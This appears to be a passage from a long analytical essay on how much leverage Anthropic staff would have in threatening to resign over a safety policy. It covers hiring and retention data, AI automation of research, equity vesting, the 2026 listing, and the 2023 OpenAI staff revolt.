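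Anthropic could easily replace most of its staff outside research. Large technology companies are hiring 25% fewer people than in 2019. Their hiring is down 48% in design, 39% in product management and 36% in marketing. SignalFire reports that there are more experienced candidates for each opening than at any time in the past decade. A few resignations in these departments would barely affect capability or safety research. Several hundred at once would hurt revenue, which reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, but it is hard to imagine so many people leaving over a safety policy unless the researchers had left first.

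People who secure computing power are an exception. Anthropic has committed to roughly $800 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count, and needs staff who can get data centres built and chips running. Losing the few who manage the largest projects could delay a model as surely as losing its researchers. In 2026 the company hired a former head of data-centre construction at Meta, so it evidently regards this experience as scarce.

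### How fast Anthropic hires

On every published measure Anthropic keeps and attracts technical staff better than its main rivals.

| Company | Staff still there after two years | Engineers hired for each one lost, 2025 | Research and engineering hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (all of Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
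| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |

The first two columns come from SignalFire's 2025 research and the last from Zeki. SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the other way, as Fortune (2025) reported. The ratio for DeepMind was almost 11 to 1.

The 80% two-year retention figure covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, so all of them arrived before Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. Losing 20% in two years is about 11% a year, slightly more than the roughly 9% SignalFire reports for engineers at large technology companies. Anthropic stood out because other AI companies were losing people even faster.

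The two hiring ratios for Anthropic, SignalFire's 2.68 and Zeki's 22, are also far apart. SignalFire counted engineers, while Zeki counted researchers and advanced engineers. Zeki used public information, which may miss some of them, and people who have just left a job may be slow to update their profiles, so the true ratio could be well below 22. Still, both firms ranked Anthropic first.

If Zeki's figures are about right, Anthropic can make up lost headcount very quickly. Nolan reports that Anthropic's research and engineering staff have grown by 152% a year since 2022. A group that began a year with 1,000 people, grew at that rate and made 22 hires per departure would hire about 1,590 people and lose about 72. At roughly 30 hires a week, it would replace forty people in nine or ten days, though replacing their knowledge would take much longer.

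Rapid growth also means that few employees have been there long. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reports an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky, made in November, that median tenure is about nine months. If he is right, about half the staff arrived around or after February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise to pause. Most of these newcomers can have little of the undocumented knowledge that makes a departure damaging. A smaller group of veterans has that knowledge and also remembers the older promises.

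A drop in recruitment could hurt a company growing this fast more than the resignations themselves. Anthropic hires 22 people for each one who leaves, so a protest that put off one recruit in twenty would lose Anthropic more people over a year than all its ordinary departures. This may be the most likely way for a few resignations to do serious damage, but it depends on why people join. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) cites a source who says Amodei has worried about recruits who come for the money and not the mission. Such recruits will not turn down an offer because a safety researcher has resigned.

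The hiring figures also predate the listing. Some of the people who left DeepMind wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before they went public, and Anthropic can no longer offer such shares. Its stock closed at about $105 on 30 November, about 26% above the offer price, so a new recruit gets less of the gain. Replacing people could be harder in 2027 than the 2025 record suggests, although the company will have more cash to offer.

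Shareholders may also react to a walkout. Anthropic was worth $1.35 trillion at its listing, so a 1% fall from that value would erase $13.5 billion, several times the cost of hiring forty star researchers. But share prices move that much on ordinary days, and leaders could reasonably ignore a drop they expected to reverse. Investors would have more reason to sell if they took the departures as a sign that the next model would be late or unsafe.

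### What changes when Claude does more of the research

Anthropic told investors in October that Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Those figures measure volume, and a model can easily write more code than a task needs, so they are weak evidence of how many engineers Anthropic could do without.

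The share of research that Claude leads is more relevant. Anthropic had its own models rate its AI research and development work, and estimated from the ratings that Claude led 26% of it in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Models may overrate work done by models, and the supervisors may have made the important judgements even where Claude did most of the work. But a constant bias could not explain such a steep rise in six months.

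Staff from METR, an outside organization, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They found that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

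Together, those two estimates suggest how much Anthropic now depends on AI for its speed. If the pace has gone from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI adds 0.72, or 38% of the current pace. People, computing power and everything else supply the other 62%. These figures are uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times under other reasonable analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

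How AI affects the staff's leverage depends on whether it replaces people's work or multiplies it. In a hypothetical case, 100 researchers each produce one unit of progress, and AI raises the total from 100 to 190. Ten of the researchers then resign, and their successors need six months to become useful.

| How AI contributes | Units lost | Share of progress lost | Weeks lost over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
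| No AI | 10 of 100 | 10% | 2.6 |
| AI produces 90 units without needing the researchers | 10 of 190 | 5% | 1.4 |
| AI multiplies everyone's work equally | 19 of 190 | 10% | 2.6 |
| Twenty experts direct AI agents that do half of all the work, and the ten who leave are all experts | 47.5 of 190 | 25% | 6.5 |

If AI works independently, it roughly halves the damage from departures. If it multiplies everyone's work equally, the damage in weeks stays the same, although each week contains more progress. Departures do more damage only if AI concentrates the work among a few people and those people leave. Even then, the expected loss at q = 0.5 is only 3.25 weeks, too little to protect a six-week delay. To protect it, all twenty experts would have to threaten to leave, which would raise the expected loss to 6.5 weeks.

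There is some evidence of this concentration. SignalFire describes senior engineers who use AI to do work that once took five or six specialists, and finds that the slow step in software has moved from writing code to reviewing it. That evidence comes mainly from large technology firms and start-ups, and research may not follow the same pattern. But the market for researchers also suggests such concentration. Axios reports that OpenAI rehired Lilian Weng in the summer of 2026, when automation was well advanced, to work on AI that improves AI. Companies would be unlikely to compete this hard for people they expected to replace within weeks.

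But some researchers told Axios that they expected to lose bargaining power as AI took over more of the work of building models, and that their skills would command a premium for only a limited time. Anthropic is trying to automate that work. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will fall behind its rivals if the plan fails. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration of AI development over the next year.

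The table's last row may also overstate how much a departing expert takes away. The AI agents stay with the company, along with their code, instructions and records. A colleague could take over some of them on the same day and ask Claude to explain what the previous supervisor had been doing. But the colleague would lack that supervisor's sense of which results to distrust, so replacement should be faster for routine projects than for the most original ones.

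Faster progress does not by itself give staff more leverage. If research moves twice as fast, a week lost to resignations sets Anthropic back twice as far, but so does a week lost to keeping a promise. Because both losses double, Anthropic's decision about whether to keep the promise stays the same.

For now, losing a few dozen senior people who direct large amounts of AI work would probably hurt Anthropic most, especially if they left together. Their leverage could weaken quickly. In November, Anthropic did not claim to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers. If it ever builds one, it could respond to a walkout by buying more computing power. The researchers' remaining leverage would then depend on what they could tell the public and how much Anthropic's leaders still wanted people to check the AI's work.

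## What leaving costs an employee: vesting, tender offers and the 2026 listing

Anthropic's leaders can discount a threat to resign if they think the employee cannot afford to leave. Much of a researcher's pay at Anthropic comes in shares, and someone who leaves at the wrong moment can lose millions of dollars' worth. The same shares have made hundreds of other employees rich enough never to work again. So the shares make some staff less likely to resign and others more likely, depending mainly on when they joined and how much they have been able to sell.

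### How a grant of shares turns into money

Anthropic pays its staff in two kinds of equity. A stock option lets an employee buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, which the company sets when it grants the option. A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to give the employee a share at no charge once they have met certain conditions, usually working for the company for a set period.

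A hypothetical researcher joins Anthropic in February 2024 with options on 160,000 shares, at an exercise price low enough to ignore. Her terms are common at American technology companies, but Anthropic's may differ.

1. **Cliff.** Nothing vests in her first year. If she leaves in January 2025, she gets no shares at all. On her first anniversary, 40,000 options vest at once.
2. **Vesting.** After that, about 3,333 more vest each month until February 2028. If she leaves before then, she keeps what has vested and loses the rest.
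3. **First chance to sell.** While the company is private, she can't sell her shares on a stock exchange. She has to wait for a tender offer, in which the company or outside investors buy shares from staff.
4. **Lock-up.** Once the company lists, there is a public market, but an agreement stops her from selling most of her shares for some months.

Years can pass between vesting and the first chance to sell shares. Wilson (2026) points out in *AI liquidity* that some employees owe tax on their shares before they can sell any to pay it. Companies arrange tender offers partly to relieve that pressure.

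### The share sales of 2025 and 2026

Anthropic arranged two sales before it listed.

| | May 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Anthropic | Outside investors |
| Company valuation | $61.5 billion | About $350 billion |
| Planned size | Several hundred million dollars | $5–6 billion |
| Who could sell | Current and former staff with at least two years' service | Current and former staff with at least one year's service |

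In the 2025 sale, employees could sell up to 20% of their equity, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to McKay's *Anthropic Launches First Employee Share Buyback at $61.5 Billion Valuation*. The $2 million cap meant that anyone with more than $10 million in shares had to keep more than 80% of their equity. Anthropic had just over 800 employees at the time, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, and only those who had joined by about May 2023 qualified.

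The 2026 sale was much larger. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation* reports a size of $5–6 billion and a shorter service requirement. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described the plan in early February, three weeks before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Some veteran employees therefore had a chance to sell shares at about the time they learned that Anthropic had dropped the promise.

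Staff may have sold less than the plan allowed. Wilson reports an estimate that employees and early investors at OpenAI and Anthropic sold about $14 billion of shares over five years, with more than $9 billion going to OpenAI's staff. That leaves less than $5 billion for everyone else, including the sellers in both of Anthropic's sales. The estimate is rough, but staff would have had reason to keep their shares if they expected the price to rise.

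Anthropic (2025) announced a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025, about three times the value at which staff had sold shares in May. Fortune (2026) reported that the valuation had reached $965 billion by May 2026, nearly three times the value in the previous winter's tender offer. These increases came partly from issuing new shares, so each old share gained somewhat less. Still, anyone who sold early to gain some independence gave up a lot of money, and colleagues who saw this had a reason not to sell next time.

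Anthropic opened both sales to former employees. If a company lets only current staff take part, people who resign may wait years to sell shares they own outright. A pending sale can also give staff a shared interest in how a crisis ends, as one did at OpenAI in November 2023.

### What the $44 million average hides

Anthropic listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) cites the final prospectus, which lists 1.774 billion shares under options and 1.027 billion under RSUs. At the offer price, those 2.8 billion shares were worth $232.5 billion, which averages $43.9 million across about 5,300 employees.

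Few employees could leave with anything like $43.9 million. The RSUs in the total, worth $85 billion, had not yet met their service condition, so anyone who resigned that day would have lost all their RSUs. Some of the options had probably not vested either. Employees must also pay to exercise options, at an average of $2.91 a share, or about $5.2 billion altogether. That is only 2% of the total, but exercise prices vary widely, because early staff received options when the shares were worth very little and later recruits generally face higher prices. Tax is a much larger deduction, and a Californian could lose close to half of a gain this large to it.

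Staff also hold the shares unevenly, which the average does not show. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*, cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million and that 600 early ones held more than $100 million. If the 2,800 includes the 600, and all of them still work there, the median employee has roughly $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. CNBC puts the number of people above $100 million lower, at 400 or more. Both figures come from models, because the prospectus does not break down the awards by employee, but both suggest that a few hundred people own a very large part of the staff's shares.

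The $232.5 billion leaves out shares that staff already own outright, so in that respect it is too low. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, puts the total gain of Anthropic's staff at $430 billion. The founders' stakes, worth about $140 billion in total, and the shares staff own outright could explain much of the difference.

All these figures move with the share price. The shares first traded publicly at $111.50 and closed that day at $97.17. By 24 November they had fallen to $81.91, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). An employee with 50,000 unvested shares would have given up $5.6 million by resigning at the first price and $4.1 million by resigning at the 24 November price.

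### When staff can sell

Non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, and can sell another 35% after Anthropic reports its 2026 results, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee*. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the wider schedule:

| Date | Shares that become free to sell |
|---|---|
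| 19 November 2026 | Up to 315 million held by staff, former staff, consultants and non-founder directors and officers |
| 15 December and 5 January | 303 million on each date |
| 19 January and 2 February | 353 million on each date |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |
| Over the following year | The rest, in stages after each set of results |

The December to February releases seem to be mainly for shareholders other than staff. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026), which describes the terms in an earlier version of the prospectus, lists those dates under "other restricted shares". If so, most staff must wait for the results, presumably in early 2027, before they can sell more. By then they will have been free to sell 45% of their shares. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders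 Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering longer lock-ups than usual. Lock-ups commonly last about six months, and some of Anthropic's will last more than a year.

A lock-up restricts what people can do with their shares wherever they work, and only vesting requires them to stay at the company. Former employees were in the same group as current staff for the first-day release, so resigning during the lock-up need not delay when someone can sell. An employee who waits for the lock-up to end before resigning may just want the cash first.

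Anthropic may also control how employees sell. In July, Reuters passed on a report that the company was considering making all staff use preset trading plans, which fix the dates and amounts of sales in advance. Executives use such plans to avoid accusations of insider trading. If Anthropic adopted this rule, a researcher who had just learned of a serious safety problem could not quickly sell a large block of shares before resigning. Even without the rule, trading on important nonpublic information is illegal, so employees who know about a breach in detail may be less free than their colleagues to sell before they object.

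### Three effects of the same shares

Unvested shares raise the cost of leaving, and cash from past share sales makes that cost easier to bear. Vested shares that an employee has not yet sold do neither, because the employee keeps them after resigning, but they lose value if a pause lowers the share price. These effects can conflict for the same person.

In February 2026, the invented researcher had $200,000 in savings, and half of her 160,000 options had vested. She sold 40,000 shares in the tender offer at an assumed $25 each. Another 30,000 options had vested by the day of the listing, when she sold 7,000 more shares at $80 each. The table excludes tax and assumes that she spends $150,000 a year if she stops working.

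| | Before the tender offer | After the tender offer | After the listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $0.2m | $1.2m | $1.76m |
| Vested but unsold shares | $2.0m | $1.0m | $5.04m |
| Unvested shares, lost if she leaves | $2.0m | $2.0m | $4.0m |
| Loss as a share of her total wealth | 48% | 48% | 37% |
| Years she could live on her cash | 1.3 | 8 | 11.7 |
| Loss on vested shares if the price falls 20% | $0.4m | $0.2m | $1.0m |

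In the tender offer she swapped shares for cash at their market value, so she became no richer, and resigning would still have cost her $2 million. But the cash extended the time she could live without another job from about 16 months to eight years. She could then have worked for a charity or a government at much lower pay, or spent a year criticising Anthropic in public.

The listing doubled the cost of leaving to $4 million. She had fewer unvested shares by then, but their price had more than tripled. The loss was also a smaller share of what she owned, so whether it ties her more tightly to the company depends on how she thinks about money. She may not care much about the last $4 million if she already has enough to live on, but she may care a great deal if she compares herself with richer colleagues.

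Unvested shares also encourage delay. At $80 a share, each extra month at Anthropic brings her about $267,000. She could intend to resign over a broken commitment and still decide every month to stay one more. That weakens a threat to leave by a certain date, which is the kind of threat most likely to affect a pending decision.

Rival AI companies often compensate senior recruits for the shares they forfeit, which would bring an employee's net loss close to zero. A nonprofit or government agency can't do this, so unvested shares discourage her more from leaving to work on safety there than from joining a competitor, even if she thinks the competitor is more dangerous than Anthropic.

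If Anthropic uses a one-year cliff, an employee who joined in February 2026 with RSUs worth $3.2 million (40,000 units) would have had none vested at the listing. If he resigned then, he would lose them all. If Kedrosky's estimate of tenure is also right, roughly half the staff could be in this position.

By contrast, an engineer who joined in 2021 would lose no shares by leaving if she has received no later grants, because her original grant would have vested in full by the end of 2025. She has also had two tender offers and a listing in which to sell. The veterans whose departures would hurt Anthropic most are therefore often the ones who can most easily afford to leave, which makes their threats to resign more credible than the sums at stake might suggest.

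Leaders can partly reverse this with new grants. If Anthropic gave the 2021 engineer another $20 million in shares, vesting over four years, she would again forfeit unvested shares by leaving. The company can afford to do this for a few key people, though an employee with $100 million may not change her plans for another $20 million.

**How vested shares affect a demand for a pause.** The 2021 engineer might own $100 million in vested shares. If a pause cut the share price by 20%, she would lose $20 million on paper. This gives her a reason not to ask for a pause, but no reason to stay, since she would bear the loss even if she left. If she thought joining a group threat would raise the chance of a pause by 30 percentage points, the expected cost to her would be 0.3 × $20 million = $6 million. For the invented researcher, with $5 million in vested shares, the expected cost would be about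 $0.3 million, far below the $4 million she would lose if the threat failed and she had to carry it out.

So the main risk for the newer researcher is losing the dispute, while for the veteran it is winning. Leaders could use a different argument to persuade each of them to keep quiet.

The 20% fall is an assumption, and a short delay may cost shareholders much less. On the day Amodei announced the training delay, the shares closed well above their price a week earlier. But other news also moved AI shares that week, and a long pause that let competitors overtake Anthropic would presumably do more damage. An employee who expects the price to recover and doesn't need to sell can also ignore a temporary fall.

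Vested options can still discourage an employee from leaving if she hasn't yet bought the shares. At many companies, these options expire about three months after an employee leaves. Suppose this rule applied to the researcher and she resigned just after the listing with 63,000 vested options. If the tax authorities treated her $5.04 million gain as income and took 40%, she would owe about $2 million, but she would have only $1.76 million in cash and couldn't sell most of the shares. She could borrow, or Anthropic could let her pay with some of the shares. If neither was possible, she would do better to wait until after the 2026 results to resign. RSUs don't create this problem, because the holder pays nothing to receive the shares and companies usually withhold some of them for tax.

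By late 2027, staff who stay will have more vested shares, fewer restrictions on selling and, if they choose to sell, much more cash. Unless Anthropic issues large new grants or the share price rises sharply, most of today's employees should find it easier to resign by then, which could make a threat to do so more believable. But automation may also be making them easier to replace over the same period, so the threat could become less damaging.

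### Founders, staff and plans to give the money away

Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to donate 80% of their equity. On the day of the listing, Fore put their stakes at about $19.9 billion each and the pledges at more than $100 billion in total. Novaknown reports that each founder sold about $280 million worth of shares at the offer price, roughly 1.4% of their stake.

If the share price fell by 10%, a founder who kept the pledge would lose about $0.4 billion of personal wealth and $1.6 billion of planned donations. The personal loss would not change how someone with $4 billion lives. The lost donations might trouble them more, since the money could have paid for medical research or work on AI safety. The pledge therefore weakens founders' selfish reason to protect the share price but leaves them a charitable one.

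People who give shares away can sometimes keep the votes attached to them. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amodei votes shares held by two charities.

Many other employees plan to give. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that staff had pledged to donate shares worth billions of dollars and that the company had committed to matching them. In its job advertisements, Anthropic once offered to add three shares for every one an employee donated, on up to half of their grant. It reduced this in later advertisements to one for one, on up to a quarter of the grant.

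Such a scheme can make resignation more expensive for an employee who plans to donate shares than for one who doesn't. Suppose the invented researcher planned to donate 25,000 of her 50,000 unvested shares, and Anthropic would match them one for one. If she left after the listing, she would lose the $2 million she meant to keep, and her chosen charities would lose $4 million. A colleague who left with the same number of unvested shares and no plans to donate would lose only the $4 million they were worth.

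Plans to donate also weaken the freedom to leave that wealth brings. Someone who already has $20 million gains little personally from another $4 million, but a charity that buys malaria nets can use a second $4 million almost as well as the first. An employee who thinks this way never has enough, and may stay at a company they distrust because each extra month funds more good work. They may dislike a pause for the same reason.

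But a donor can reject this trade. If they believe a decision seriously raises the risk of a catastrophe, a few million dollars for charity will not make up for it, especially if the charity's purpose is to reduce that risk. The Anthropic employee who kept a list of reasons to quit had decided in advance to ignore pledged donations for much the same reason. Donating vested shares early also makes leaving easier, because the donor can no longer lose them by resigning, and a charity that sells them promptly no longer depends on Anthropic's share price.

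On balance, plans to give away unvested or matched shares probably strengthen the tie to Anthropic, while completed gifts weaken it.

### Whether equity changes who leaves

Research on other companies supports the idea that vesting delays departures. In *The Option to Quit* (2018), Aldatmaz, Ouimet and Van Wesep studied American firms that gave options to large parts of their workforce. Staff turnover fell after a big grant, then rose in the third year by about as much as it had fallen in total. Most of the people the options kept seem to have postponed leaving, as the hypothetical researcher might do from month to month.

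A stock market listing can also prompt departures. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), Bernstein compared companies that listed with companies that applied to list and then withdrew. The listed companies lost more of their skilled inventors, though they also attracted new ones, and the inventors who stayed produced less valuable patents. The companies he studied were far smaller than Anthropic, and probably few of their employees became as rich. If the pattern holds, Anthropic should expect to lose some of its best researchers in the next few years whatever it does about safety. That would make protest resignations harder to identify, and leaders could tell themselves that anyone who threatened to leave was probably going anyway.

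Pay advisers often see a tender offer as a way to keep staff. Wilson's article describes such sales as easing the frustration of employees who are rich on paper but cannot pay a tax bill. Some who would have left out of frustration may stay once they can sell. The researcher's case suggests that a sale can also make leaving easier, because employees with moral doubts may then be able to act on them.

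It is too early to tell whether the listing will lead to an exodus at Anthropic itself. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the morning of the listing, and the shares have traded for only two weeks since. Most staff can't sell the bulk of their shares until after the 2026 results, so a wave of departures, if it comes, is more likely in the spring of 2027.

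Anthropic has tried to hire people who care less about the money. Fore reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that the company asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Most candidates can guess the answer the interviewer wants, but the question may still put off a few who want the job only for the shares. Those who really would stay if the stock became worthless should also be more willing to give up their shares over a broken promise.

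### What former employees may say

A resignation does more damage to a company's reputation if the employee can explain why they left. Non-disparagement agreements, in which someone promises not to criticise a former employer, can prevent that explanation, and some departing employees also promise not to reveal that they have signed one.

Anthropic used non-disparagement agreements in its early years. In mid-2024, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote there that the company had asked at least some employees to sign them and keep them secret. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had routinely included the terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this practice conflicted with Anthropic's mission and that the company had been removing the terms since 1 June. He also said that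 anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce the terms against people who wanted to raise safety concerns.

McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic had never tied these agreements to vested equity. That made them much weaker than OpenAI's exit agreements, which had just caused a scandal by threatening departing employees' vested shares. Someone who refused to sign at Anthropic might have given up severance pay, but would have kept their vested shares. People who resign in protest often receive no severance, so the company may have had little to offer them in return for silence.

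Even so, secret agreements made it hard for outsiders to tell whether people who left before mid-2024 and stayed silent had no complaint or thought they could not voice one. Since then, Anthropic has written its promise not to use such agreements against safety concerns into the Responsible Scaling Policy. Former employees must still protect trade secrets and other confidential information, which can stop them from publishing the evidence for a complaint. Those who still hold many shares also lose money if what they say makes investors sell.

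## Acting together: the OpenAI staff revolt of November 2023

Shares usually give individual employees a reason to stay at a company, but they can also give a whole workforce the same reason to revolt. In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI threatened to leave unless the board brought back the chief executive it had just dismissed. Staff were about to sell some of their shares, and the sale depended on his return. The board gave way within two days. The revolt is the clearest evidence so far that AI staff can overturn a decision by threatening to leave, but OpenAI's staff used the threat against the board, whose job was to keep the company's leaders in check.

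### From dismissal to return

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI at the time, and its directors answered to the nonprofit's mission of making AI safe and widely beneficial, not to investors. On Friday 17 November, four of the directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board, and he resigned that evening. Two leading researchers on GPT-4, Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor, quit as well, according to the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis.

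That weekend the remaining directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would take over OpenAI. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, another Anthropic founder, joined a call about it. He opposed the idea and the other directors were more open to it, but Anthropic raised practical obstacles and the talks soon ended.

On Sunday Altman came to the office to negotiate. The board had made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, who had run the video-streaming site Twitch, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and shortly afterwards its head, Satya Nadella, announced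 that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group there.

Staff debated through the night and published a letter to the board on Monday. WIRED's *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* printed it in full. The signers did not commit to leaving, writing only that they "may choose to resign" and join the new Microsoft group. They added, without setting a date, that they would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned, the board appointed two new lead independent directors, and Altman and Brockman got their jobs back.

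The number of signatures grew quickly. By late morning in New York, more than 500 people had signed, according to Shontell's *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (2023). The Decoder (2023) reported a count of about 650 from Lilian Weng, who then worked at OpenAI. WIRED reported 738 by 5:10 p.m. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* put the total at 747 of about 770 employees, or 97%, by the end of the day.

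The directors still did not give in that night. A person with direct knowledge of the talks told the newspaper that the directors were ready to find out whether staff would really resign. Late on Tuesday they agreed to reinstate Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, but D'Angelo stayed, so the signers did not get quite everything they had asked for.

### Why the board could not ignore the threat

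The letter said that Microsoft had assured staff there was a job for each of them. This removed most of the usual risks of resigning, including that of being one of only a few to leave. Other employers were also trying to hire OpenAI staff. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, and extended the offer to staff on American visas. Including visa holders mattered because foreign employees who leave a job may also lose the right to stay in the country.

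Microsoft's promise to OpenAI's staff was weaker than it looked, because Microsoft had not publicly confirmed that it would hire all of them and had agreed only verbally to match their pay. But the board had to judge how likely staff were to leave, and it could not count on Microsoft backing out. Nadella testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had made contingency plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

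The offer also changed what the board stood to lose. In their letter, the staff accused the directors of telling executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that Toner had said something like this after executives warned that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. A director who thinks that way puts a low value on D, the damage from departures, and is hard to threaten. But if the staff moved to Microsoft together, they would carry on the same research at a company where OpenAI's directors had no say, so the board would lose its oversight without slowing the technology down.

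**The staff had a leader to follow.** Altman set up what he called a "sort of government-in-exile" at his house and spent more than twelve hours a day on calls, according to a New Yorker investigation quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*. Most of the company's top executives took his side, so an ordinary employee who signed was usually agreeing with their own boss. Shontell understood that one of OpenAI's venture capital investors had helped draft the letter, which would mean it was not purely a staff initiative.

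**The staff demanded that Altman return as chief executive, and anyone could check whether the board had complied.** Because the demand was simple, staff with very different views of Altman, the board and AI safety could all sign the same letter.

Dozens of employees had already posted the same sentence on X on Sunday night, "OpenAI is nothing without its people". Once the letter was out, employees who were still hesitating could see from the running total how many others had signed. This information drives a threshold cascade, in which each person joins once enough others have. Past a certain point, it was probably safer to sign than not to, because if Altman returned he could easily find out who the last few dozen holdouts were.

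**The board had nobody else to run the company.** None of the three outside directors worked at OpenAI, and Sutskever had changed sides by Monday. Shear had just arrived. Customers were already approaching OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Cohere, so the board could not spend months hiring a new workforce.

Investors were also pressing the board. Some were considering writing down their stakes to zero, apparently to force the directors out, and others were exploring legal action. Nadella denied having demanded Altman's return, but he acknowledged that he and his colleagues had discussed 14 possible directors and that Microsoft's side had vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. The summary of Karen Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI* on Pedro Doria's wiki describes the board as having the legal authority and staff, executives, investors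 and Microsoft as having the real power. Those groups all wanted the same outcome, so it is impossible to say what the staff letter would have achieved alone. The board held out for another day after almost everyone had signed. Still, the investors' and Microsoft's plans depended on keeping the staff together, and it is hard to see how they could have succeeded if most employees had backed the board.

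### The share sale

Thrive Capital, a venture firm, was leading a tender offer for OpenAI shares that valued the company at $86 billion. The offer was due to close in early December, and no money had changed hands. Thrive put it on hold within hours of Altman's dismissal and suggested that it would go ahead only if he returned.

Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell either no longer expected the sale to happen or expected a lower price. In the week before, private sellers had been offering blocks of shares at prices that valued OpenAI at more than $100 billion. That market dried up on Friday.

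Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and perhaps more, according to The Information. If current staff had sold $1 billion of stock, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The real average was probably lower, because former employees and other holders could sell too. Long-serving staff also had far more to sell than recent recruits.

Employees stood to lose more than the money from the sale. A typical OpenAI equity package was worth $2 million over four years, or $500,000 a year, on top of a base salary that usually started at $300,000. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* gives these figures in its summary of interviews by Business Insider. One employee doubted that Microsoft would pay for the OpenAI equity that people left behind.

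This made the revolt self-reinforcing. Each colleague who seemed likely to leave made OpenAI shares less valuable to those who stayed, which gave them less reason to stay. By Monday afternoon, an employee who cared only about money could see that refusing to sign would not protect the shares, which would recover if the letter worked and might be worth nothing if it failed.

The sale resumed when Altman returned. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) reported that it closed the following February, later than planned but at the original price.

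### Why people signed

Money plainly mattered. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues more broadly that most staff preferred a conventional start-up, in which their equity could be worth millions, to the slow and cautious organisation the board could have tried to restore. The desire for money is hard to separate from the desire to build products quickly, because people who like building products quickly also tend to like it when those products raise the share price.

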